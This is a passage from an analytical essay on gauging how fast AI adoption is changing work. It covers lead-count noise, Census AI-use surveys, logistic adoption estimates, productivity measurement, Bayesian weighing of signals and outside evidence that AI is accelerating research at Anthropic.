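In a hypothetical year, an agency's monthly leads fall from 20 to 14, its win rate stays at 25%, and its average project grows from $10,000 to $14,000. The value of new work falls only from $50,000 to $49,000 a month. The agency would overestimate the decline if it tracked only leads, and would miss the change in demand if it tracked only revenue. A plausible explanation is that clients now do small jobs with AI and still hire the agency for large ones. This pattern resembles Upwork's recent results.

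The reasons lost leads give for not hiring can show directly that they used AI instead, but these reasons are incomplete. Clients who never enquire because they already use AI leave no record, and a polite client may say "no budget" after using a chatbot for the work. A rising share of lost leads who say "we used AI" is therefore good evidence of substitution, but a low share is only weak evidence against it.

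### How much of a fall is noise

Suppose a seller normally gets 20 qualified leads a month and they arrive independently of one another. The monthly count then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random arrivals at a constant average rate. The chance of getting 12 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 12) = Σ e^(−20) × 20^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to 12, which is about 0.039

So a month with a 40% drop or worse happens 3.9% of the time even though nothing has changed. Over a year of monthly checks, the chance of at least one such false alarm is

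1 − (1 − 0.039)^12 ≈ 0.38

A seller who waits for two such months in a row before raising the alarm will raise a false one in about 1.6% of years, but will also take longer to detect a real fall.

| True average per month | Months with 12 or fewer leads | Average wait for one such month | Average wait for two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no change) | 3.9% | 26 months | 57 years |
| 16 | 19% | 5 months | 32 months |
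| 14 | 36% | 2.8 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 79% | 1.3 months | 2.9 months |

The two-month rule works well if leads halve, but it is far too slow for a 20% fall, which yearly totals detect better. Normal variation between two years is about 43 leads either way, so a drop from 240 leads to 192 is unlikely to be chance, while a 3% drop to 233 is well within the normal range. With only their own records, a seller can therefore detect an abrupt fall within a few months but can't distinguish a slow decline from no decline.

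Monthly lead counts usually vary more than a Poisson model implies. One conference talk may bring in five leads in a week, and August may be quiet every year. Under a negative binomial model with twice the Poisson variance, 12 or fewer leads arrive in 11% of months, and the chance of a false alarm within a year rises to about 75%. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years removes the seasonal variation.

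Splitting the count by service makes a false alarm more likely. If five independent services each have a 3.9% chance of a false alarm every month, there will be at least one in 91% of years. It is safer to choose one or two services in advance and treat surprises in the others as something to investigate.

The comparison service adds noise of its own. Suppose an agency's copywriting leads fall from 60 to 36 a quarter while its event-management leads fall from 50 to 40. Copywriting has kept 60% of its leads and event management 80%, so copywriting has done 25% worse (0.6/0.8 = 0.75). But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% worse to 35% better. Even with four times as many leads in every category, it would run from 44% worse to roughly no difference. Hui, Reshef and Zhou could detect a 2% effect with the same kind of comparison because they had a whole marketplace's records.

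### Other reasons for leads to change

The business cycle can affect the number of both kinds of lead. Consulting revenues had recently shrunk for the first time since the pandemic lockdowns, but forecasters predicted that technology consulting would grow 7% in 2026, according to Consultancy.uk's *Global technology consulting market to surpass $400 billion in 2026* (2025). Some of this year's enquiries about AI may therefore come from clients who are buying more advice of every kind. A comparison service helps correct for this only if a recession or recovery would affect its clients about as much as it affects AI clients.

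AI is also changing how buyers find sellers. Google now sends Upwork fewer visitors, especially from searches that do not name the company, and Upwork's chief executive said in August that the effect had not stabilised. PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026) reports that Fiverr is restructuring because of what its chief executive considers a fundamental upheaval in search. If a seller's search leads fall from ten a month to four while referrals stay at ten, buyers may want as much work as before but find sellers elsewhere. A similar fall in search leads for the comparison service would strengthen that explanation. Changes in search and falling demand can overlap, though, because someone who asks an AI assistant to recommend a translator may then let the assistant translate the document.

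Automated enquiries can raise the count. Since August, AI agents have been able to search Upwork's marketplace and draft job posts, and the value of work that began this way more than doubled between September and October. Some of these requests lead to paid work, so a seller who discards them all could lose business. But when a request takes almost no effort to write, one buyer can send it to 50 sellers. If raw enquiries double from 40 to 80 a month and qualified ones stay at 20, demand has probably not changed.

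Changes in pricing affect the dollar value of projects and sometimes the number of leads. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, argue that clients find it harder to see what a project costs to produce once consultants use AI behind the scenes. They expect hourly fees to give way to mixtures of fixed payments, subscriptions and payment for results. If a consultant who charges $150 an hour uses AI to finish a 100-hour project in 50 hours, the bill for the same request drops from $15,000 to $7,500. A client on a subscription might also enquire once a year instead of four times. Recording each project's scope alongside its price makes both changes visible.

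Changes in marketing are easier to account for, as long as the seller records when they happened. Upwork planned to spend an extra $5–10 million on marketing in the second half of 2026, so its client numbers could recover even if demand for freelancers did not.

New competitors can sharply reduce each seller's leads even when total enquiries stay the same. If 50 copywriters share 1,000 enquiries a month, each gets 20. If AI makes the work easy enough for 30 more people to offer it, each gets 12.5. Sellers can check for this by pooling their counts, perhaps through a trade association, and by recording how many rivals clients say they approached. Pooling also reduces random noise. Ten sellers who each expect 20 leads a month expect 200 together, and chance alone would bring that total to 160 or fewer in well under 1% of months. Pooling doesn't correct for a recession or a change at Google,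 which would affect all ten sellers at once.

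## Confirming the picture with adoption, employment and productivity figures

Client leads, agent scores and capital spending can all change without AI spreading through the economy, so anyone tracking them should also check whether more firms are using AI and whether jobs and productivity then change. Official figures on adoption, employment and productivity are published with a delay, which adds to however long AI takes to have an effect.

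| US measure | New readings | Delay before publication | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI | Every two weeks | About two and a half weeks | A new sample every year, and two changes of wording since 2025 |
| Jobs and unemployment | Monthly | About a week | Revisions to job counts in the next two months, then a yearly correction from tax records |
| Job openings and layoffs | Monthly | About five weeks | A revision the next month, then yearly |
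| Labour productivity | Quarterly | Five or six weeks | A revision about a month later, then yearly |
| Output by industry | Quarterly | About three months | Yearly revisions |

Revisions to employment figures can be as large as the effect AI is expected to have. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted jobs in March 2025 by 911,000, or 0.6%. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, who expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years. A cut of that size would be hard to see in the first estimates of total employment.

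### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most frequent national measure of AI use. Its sample contains about 1.2 million businesses in six panels (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Each panel answers every 12 weeks for a year, so two consecutive readings come from different firms.

The Bureau used to ask whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, which left out uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. The Economic Innovation Group notes that the share on that question rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was 17.3%. Most of that jump probably came from the new question. If the two series were joined, the two-month rise would imply, on a logistic curve,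 that AI would go from 10% to 90% of firms in 14 months.

The old question had also led to premature talk of a slowdown. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cited a late-2025 estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest businesses. But Willison's chart of answers to the new question, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), shows that use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October.

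The series broke again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. An executive order had required federal agencies to use the new name. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the uncertainty. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small fall in the headline figure is not good evidence that firms stopped using AI.

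### How fast use is growing

In round numbers, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% around November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%,

r = [ ln(0.22/0.78) − ln(0.18/0.82) ] / (8/12) ≈ 0.38 a year

and the time from 10% to 90%, ln(81)/r, is about 12 years.

This result is sensitive to rounding and to the end date. Kent Applied, a consultancy, lists every Census reading in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, including 17.3% for mid-November and 21.8% for late July. Those unrounded figures give 10.6 years instead of 12. Extending the period to 4 October, when the share was 24.6%, gives 8.7 years.

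The estimate depends as much on the starting date. Measured up to October, it is 9 years if we start from the 25 January reading but 6.7 years if we start from the next one, because the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in between. Much of that fall is probably because the survey rotates between panels of firms. The 17.5% should come from the same panel that gave 17.3% twelve weeks earlier, and that panel's use of AI had barely changed.

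Averaging six consecutive readings avoids this problem because each panel counts once. The table applies the same formula to each average and the previous one.

| 12 weeks ending | Average share of firms using AI | Implied r (per year) | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 0.30 | 15 years |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 0.51 | 8.6 years |
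| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 0.64 | 6.9 years |

The implied time from the first average to the last is about nine years. The value of r has doubled, which suggests that adoption sped up during 2026. If use followed a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, r would be the same in every row.

But the last row may not be comparable with the others. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* shows that the previous year's sample closed on 26 July, so all six readings in that row seem to come from new firms. If those firms happened to use AI slightly more, raising the average by half a point, the true r for the last row would be about 0.52, the same as in the row above. The ceiling is also uncertain, and lowering it from 100% of firms to 50% reduces the nine-year estimate to 6.7 years.

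Firms' plans give a little advance warning of changes in adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 around 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and that adoption matched this by the end of June. In a Census supplement covering November 2025 to January 2026, described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), firms' answers implied that 22% would use AI within six months. Six months later, adoption was between 20.6% and 21.8%, slightly less than planned.

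*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI agents, meaning it had moved beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. According to Gallup figures in *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, 52% of US employees used AI at work in May 2026, up from 21% in 2023. *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports an OECD projection that about 45% of firms in member countries will use AI by 2030, up from 20.3% in 2025.

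| Measure | Earlier share | Later share | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI (Census averages) | 17.9% | 23.3% | 9 years |
| US firms with at least 250 employees using AI (Census averages) | About 30% | 40.7% | 6 years |
| US employees using AI at work (Gallup) | 21% | 52% | 9 years |
| Large organisations scaling agents (McKinsey) | 27% | 40% | 7.5 years |
| Smaller organisations scaling agents (McKinsey) | 22% | 22% | No growth |
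| Firms in OECD countries using AI (OECD projection) | 20.3% | About 45% | 19 years |

All of these estimates assume a ceiling of 100%. Most of the growing US measures imply six to nine years, which is gradual for someone who needs four years to retrain. That is much shorter than the twenty years that would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim of change over decades, but their claim is about economic effects, which come later than use.

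### Use and intensity of use

The Census survey counts a firm as an AI user whether one employee consults a chatbot or agents handle every invoice. It also counts all firms equally, regardless of size. In the Census supplement, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

AI use within firms is often limited. According to a summary of the supplement published by the National Academies, 57% of firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions, and 66% use it only to help with tasks, without replacing any. Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number.

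Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week using it. If AI doubled what an executive got done in those 1.5 hours, it would add about 4% to the output of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. According to 24 Chasa, an October 2026 revision covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries and raises the share of firms using AI to 78%. The executives still estimate that AI has added only 0.2% to annual productivity growth and has left employment essentially unchanged.

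Spending is even more uneven. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in September 2026, though Ramp's customers are not a national sample. Inc. Russia reports that, in Ramp's October figures, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. That 1% provides 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. A count of businesses using AI would miss nearly all growth in these firms' spending, because they are already included.

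When prices fall, spending can understate how much customers use AI. In October, AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% while the average price of a million tokens fell 21%. If the two figures cover the same purchases, the number of tokens rose by about 29% in one month (1.0165/0.79 = 1.29). Some of the fall in price may come from customers switching to cheaper models, in which case they may have used more tokens without getting more work done.

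Customer support's share of AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. If that growth continues, customer support work could change abruptly while the national share of firms using AI rises by less than a percentage point a month.

### Profits and planned job cuts

Reported profits from AI have not risen with the spread of agents. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as last year. The share who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant stayed at about 6%. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

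The 37% comes from a yes-or-no question, so it could miss growing effects at firms that already said yes, though the flat 6% makes large hidden gains less likely. Respondents also have to guess what their organisation would have earned without AI. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and would normally have an incentive to report good news, which makes the flat results more credible.

The same survey is a reason to distrust forecasts of job cuts. Last year 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but only about half that share now report reductions. This year 39% expect reductions over the next year. If the same proportion holds, about one organisation in five will have cut jobs because of AI by mid-2027.

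### Why more code did not mean as much more software

Agents are most useful in software development, so gains should show up there first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months. The chief technology officer measured output by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that the company accepted. The company did not limit how much AI its staff could use.

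The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing as the developer gained experience. Output across the company came close to doubling only in the tenth month. It rose much more in newer parts of the code than in older parts, where it hardly rose at all.

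Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose from near zero to about 90%. AI use therefore rose abruptly inside this company, but output took most of a year to double, even under conditions that He and colleagues consider unusually favourable. The developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

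The extra work fell on code reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of changes, but the study ended before any slow-building problems could appear.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed output closer to the customer. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A bottleneck could produce such numbers. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by

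1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) − 1 ≈ 30%

If AI mainly speeds up writing code, the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing and reviewing, would limit the gain. Downloads depend on users, who don't need more software just because developers can write it faster. Someone who tracked only lines of code or pull requests would therefore greatly overestimate the economic effect.

### Young workers

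The best-known sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by Stanford's Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Its August 2026 update found no widespread displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

This is a relative gap, so its meaning depends on the comparison group. The original 2025 study mainly compared workers in exposed occupations with workers of the same age in the least exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. A 19% gap could mean that exposed jobs fell from 1,000 to 810 while other jobs stayed at 1,000. It could equally mean that exposed jobs stayed at 1,000 while the others grew to 1,235, which would worry a student far less.

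Lambert and Schindler point to remote work as another explanation. Jobs that AI can help with are mostly done at a computer, so many can be done from home. If firms find it harder to train beginners remotely, they might hire fewer of them even without AI. Comparing exposed jobs done in an office with exposed jobs done from home could help separate the two explanations. If the gap is the same in both groups, remote work is unlikely to be the main cause.

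Slower hiring can reduce employment quickly in such a narrow age group, because about a quarter of its members turn 26 each year. If firms that normally hire people at 22 suddenly hired half as many, employment in the group would fall by an eighth in the first year and by a quarter after two, even if nobody lost a job. Soto and colleagues cite early research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum that also found AI affecting young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs, in which case layoff figures would understate the risk to people about to graduate.

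Youth unemployment can mislead too, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. A fall in the share of young people working or looking for work would reveal this. Soto and colleagues warn that fewer entry-level jobs could do lasting damage, since juniors would miss the experience they need for senior work.

If the whole gap has opened since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen relative to their peers by an average of just over 5% a year. At that rate, their relative employment would halve in about 12 years. The decline is gradual on average, but it may have been faster recently, and hiring must have fallen more steeply than employment.

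### Investment before measured gains

Flat productivity figures are hard to interpret because a new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they benefit, and statisticians count the wages firms pay for these changes but not most of the value the changes create.

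A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. When it moves five of them from their normal work to redesigning how it uses AI, measured output falls to 95 with the same staff. Productivity appears to drop by 5%, even though the firm has created something valuable. Once the redesign is finished, the five return to their normal work and the 100 employees together produce 110 units. Productivity then appears to rise by 16% from its low point, although it is only 10% higher than at the start. The later figures exaggerate progress because the redesign contributes to output but isn't counted among the firm's assets.

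The J-curve concerns this unmeasured investment. National accounts already count data centres and servers, so record capital spending alone does not explain why measured productivity is flat.

Electricity took a long time to pass through this phase. 24 Chasa cites the economist Paul David's finding that electricity began to affect productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, about four decades after its introduction. Owners had replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old factory layouts.

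The theory sets no limit on how long the dip will last, so people can use it to explain away weak productivity figures indefinitely. It becomes testable if firms report their spending on training and reorganisation. If firms spend heavily on both for several years and still see no gains, AI itself is probably less useful than they hoped.

To compare industries, Soto and colleagues calculate productivity growth as growth in inflation-adjusted output minus growth in total hours worked. They count information, finance, and professional and business services as highly exposed to AI, and industries such as construction, transport and hospitality as having low exposure. Productivity grows faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all groups have been fairly consistent over time.

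The relevant measure is therefore the change in the exposed industries' lead in productivity growth over less exposed ones. For example, productivity in the exposed industries might have grown 2.5% a year before generative AI and 3% a year since, while growth in the less exposed industries rose from 0.5% to 1%. The lead would be two percentage points in both periods, so the faster growth would not be evidence of an AI effect.

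Even this comparison can miss real gains. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a consulting firm uses AI to write twice as many reports and charges half as much for each, its revenue doesn't change. Unless statisticians account for the lower price, they will record no improvement. A factory that buys the cheaper reports may look more productive instead, so the gain would appear in an industry less exposed to AI.

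### Readings that would count against gradual change

The Census average gives the clearest test for 2027. Starting from 23.3%, it would reach about 27% a year later if adoption takes twenty years to go from 10% to 90%, about 33% if it takes nine years, and about 48% if it takes four. The new wording and sample could shift the figure by a point or two, which is small compared with these differences.

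| Measure | Would fit gradual change | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US firms using AI, average for the 12 weeks to early October 2027 | 27–33% | About 48% or more |
| McKinsey's 2027 survey | Agents keep spreading at large organisations while few attribute much of their profit to AI | Agents spread quickly at smaller organisations too, and the share with large profit effects rises well above 6% |
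| Employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25, by August 2027 | About 23% | 30% or more, with similar gaps appearing among experienced workers |
| Layoffs and openings in information and professional services | Slow hiring and few layoffs | Layoffs rise for several months without a matching rise in openings elsewhere |
| Productivity in exposed industries | Their usual lead over other industries | A lead that grows by two points or more for at least a year and survives revision |

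The threshold for productivity is deliberately high. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, or about half a point a year, which ordinary variation could hide. A two-point rise would be about four times that yearly gain.

A jump in the number of firms using AI would be the weakest evidence in the table, because a firm can count as a user by buying a single subscription. It would be much stronger evidence if the median firm's spending also rose well above $16 per employee a month.

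## Combining the signals and allowing for what they miss

Agent reliability, capital spending and client leads will often give conflicting evidence about the pace of adoption, and it is easy to trust whichever signal supports a view one already holds. Deciding in advance how much weight to give each signal makes this harder.

### Setting the readings in advance

1. Define the rival predictions precisely enough that one can turn out wrong. A translator with four years to retrain might call change abrupt if AI's share of translation work goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in under four years, starting before 2030. Any other outcome counts as gradual for this purpose.
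2. Choose a reading for each signal, with a date and a named source, before the data arrive.
3. Estimate how probable that reading is on each view. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Do the same for the chance that the reading does not occur.
4. Update on fixed dates, such as a week after hyperscalers publish their quarterly results, and leave product launches until then.

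The arithmetic uses odds, which are the probability of abrupt change divided by the probability of gradual change:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Reading over the next year | Probability if change is abrupt | Probability if it is gradual | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best 80% time horizon rises at least fivefold on one task suite | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
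| Hyperscaler capital spending, adjusted for prices, rises at least 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| A seller's leads for help with adopting AI rise at least 20% | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The last column matters as much as the one before it, because someone who counts a fivefold rise as evidence but ignores its absence can only become more convinced that change will be abrupt. If the translator starts with a 20% probability of abrupt change and the horizon does not rise fivefold, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

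### A worked example

A 20% probability of abrupt change means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If all three readings occur and are independent on each view, the new odds are

0.25 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.9

which is a probability of 0.9/1.9, or 47%. If spending and leads merely repeat what the time horizon has already shown, only the first ratio counts. The odds are then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability is 33%.

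The result also depends on the starting probability, so two people who agree on every ratio can still disagree about what will happen. With the same readings, someone who began at 50% would reach 78% if the signals are independent and 67% if the last two are repeats.

### Why the signals may repeat one another

When models improve, hyperscalers want more data centres and businesses ask consultants about agents, so one good year of model development could raise all three signals. More computing power, in turn, helps companies develop better models.

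The table's ratio of 1.5 for spending could come about in exactly this way. Suppose that spending has a 70% chance of growing this fast if the time horizon has risen fivefold and a 20% chance if it has not, whichever view is right. Before anyone knows the horizon, fast spending growth has a probability of

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% if change is abrupt

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% if change is gradual

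That gives a ratio of 1.5. But once the horizon has risen fivefold, the probability is 70% under both views, so the ratio is 1 and spending adds no evidence for either.

The signals probably overlap only in part. A crude compromise is to take the square root of each likelihood ratio after the first, which halves its weight. The example then gives 40%. A better method is to estimate how probable the new reading was under each view, given everything already known. A jump in spending straight after an impressive launch adds little evidence. Cloud revenue from ordinary businesses that pay out of their own earnings adds more, because better models alone do not guarantee it.

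Expert opinions can also repeat evidence that has already been counted. Several forecasters became more worried in November after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called that report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. These changes of mind are weaker evidence for anyone who has already counted METR's report.

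### When the signals disagree

If agents become more reliable while a seller's leads hold steady, the agents may still fall short of the break-even success rate for that seller's work. Testing them on the seller's past jobs would show whether they do. If the agents exceed that rate, buyers may be slow to react, and how long leads continue to hold steady becomes evidence about the pace of adoption.

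In a hypothetical case, an agent passes the threshold in January, when the seller estimates a 33% chance of abrupt change. The chance that leads are still steady in March is 70% if change is abrupt and 90% if it is gradual. If they are steady, the ratio of those chances, 0.78, lowers the estimate to 28%. The chance that leads are still steady in December is 20% if change is abrupt and 70% if it is gradual. If they are, the ratio for the whole year is 0.29, which lowers the original 33% to about 13%.

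If spending rises while reliability stalls, companies may be overbuilding, as railway and telecom investors did, or they may be serving more customers with the models they already have. Cloud revenue helps distinguish the two. If it keeps pace with new capacity, use is spreading without better agents, which fits gradual change. If it slows, overbuilding is more likely. Reliability may also only appear to stall, because a test has become too easy to measure further progress or a company has not released its best model. In either case, the apparent stall is weak evidence about the speed of change.

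A fall in leads is much weaker evidence of abrupt adoption if demand for other services falls too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of copywriting leads halving in a normal year is 60% if adoption is abrupt and 10% if it is gradual, a ratio of 6. In a deep recession the chances might be 70% and 50%, a ratio of only 1.4. The seller should decide in advance how to choose between the two sets of numbers, for example by using the recession set if leads for a comparison service have fallen by a fifth.

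### What outsiders cannot see in the laboratories

AI could speed up AI research inside a company before better agents reach the market or customers change what they buy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public test scores cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its Claude models carry out. Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from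 a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

If the share of work that Claude leads follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its rise from 1% to 26% in six months implies that it would go from 10% to 90% in about seven months. For US firms' use of AI, the equivalent rise would take about nine years. But the index counts tasks that pass a threshold, so a single new model can push many tasks past it at once. The last tasks may also be much harder to hand over.

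The method could also produce errors. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. If Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution, both steps could share that error. A high share of tasks also need not mean much faster progress, since the remaining 74% may include the most important decisions.

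### Whether progress has doubled

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a two-part threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

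Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

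Anthropic has since changed its position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

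The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best guess is a twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.3 to 3. One input to that estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

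Much of this pattern comes from models that outsiders could not use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

The strongest objection Rodriguez found came from Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and after allowing for that, Ord sees a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores were only the unredacted part. That may be right, but outsiders cannot verify it. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* lists further doubts that METR raised.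 Tasks that are easy to check may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

Staff estimates are much higher and deserve less weight. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February risk report, but a review by METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. The staff estimate could still be compatible with the lower one, since overall progress would double if AI made 55% of the research 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

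### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A constant doubling of pace and a pace that keeps doubling lead to very different futures. At a constant double rate, Anthropic would make six years of progress, by its old standard, in the next three years. But faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Rodriguez imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. After the first year, the remaining steps take

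6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

however many of them there are. Cotra reaches a similar result, that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation depends on each step taking half as long as the one before. If each step took only a tenth less time, the year after the first would bring about two and a quarter years of progress instead of an unlimited amount. Which case is closer to the truth depends on bottlenecks. METR found no significant bottlenecks that it expected to hold back progress over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

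Some signs point to bottlenecks elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code. One comment in an online discussion that Kwa started about researcher productivity at Anthropic suggests that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes a twofold boost to researchers even in its slow scenario, where progress stays slow because each new model is also harder to train. METR's finding goes further than that scenario because it concerns the pace of progress, not only researchers' productivity.

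Naam calculates that agents at Google and OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take minutes, which is another reason for caution. But the success rate on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, and at that pace it would rise from 10% to 90% in about two and a half years.

A doubled pace of research is substantial evidence for an intelligence explosion before 2029. It is weaker evidence that AI will take over translation or bookkeeping within four years, because most people who expect gradual adoption also expect capabilities to improve fast.

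Warnings can also come late. If METR is right, the speed-up began in October 2025, and outsiders got their first independent estimate of it 13 months later. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

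An outsider can allow roughly for the delay. If the best internal model is L months ahead of the best public one, and time horizons double every d months, the internal horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

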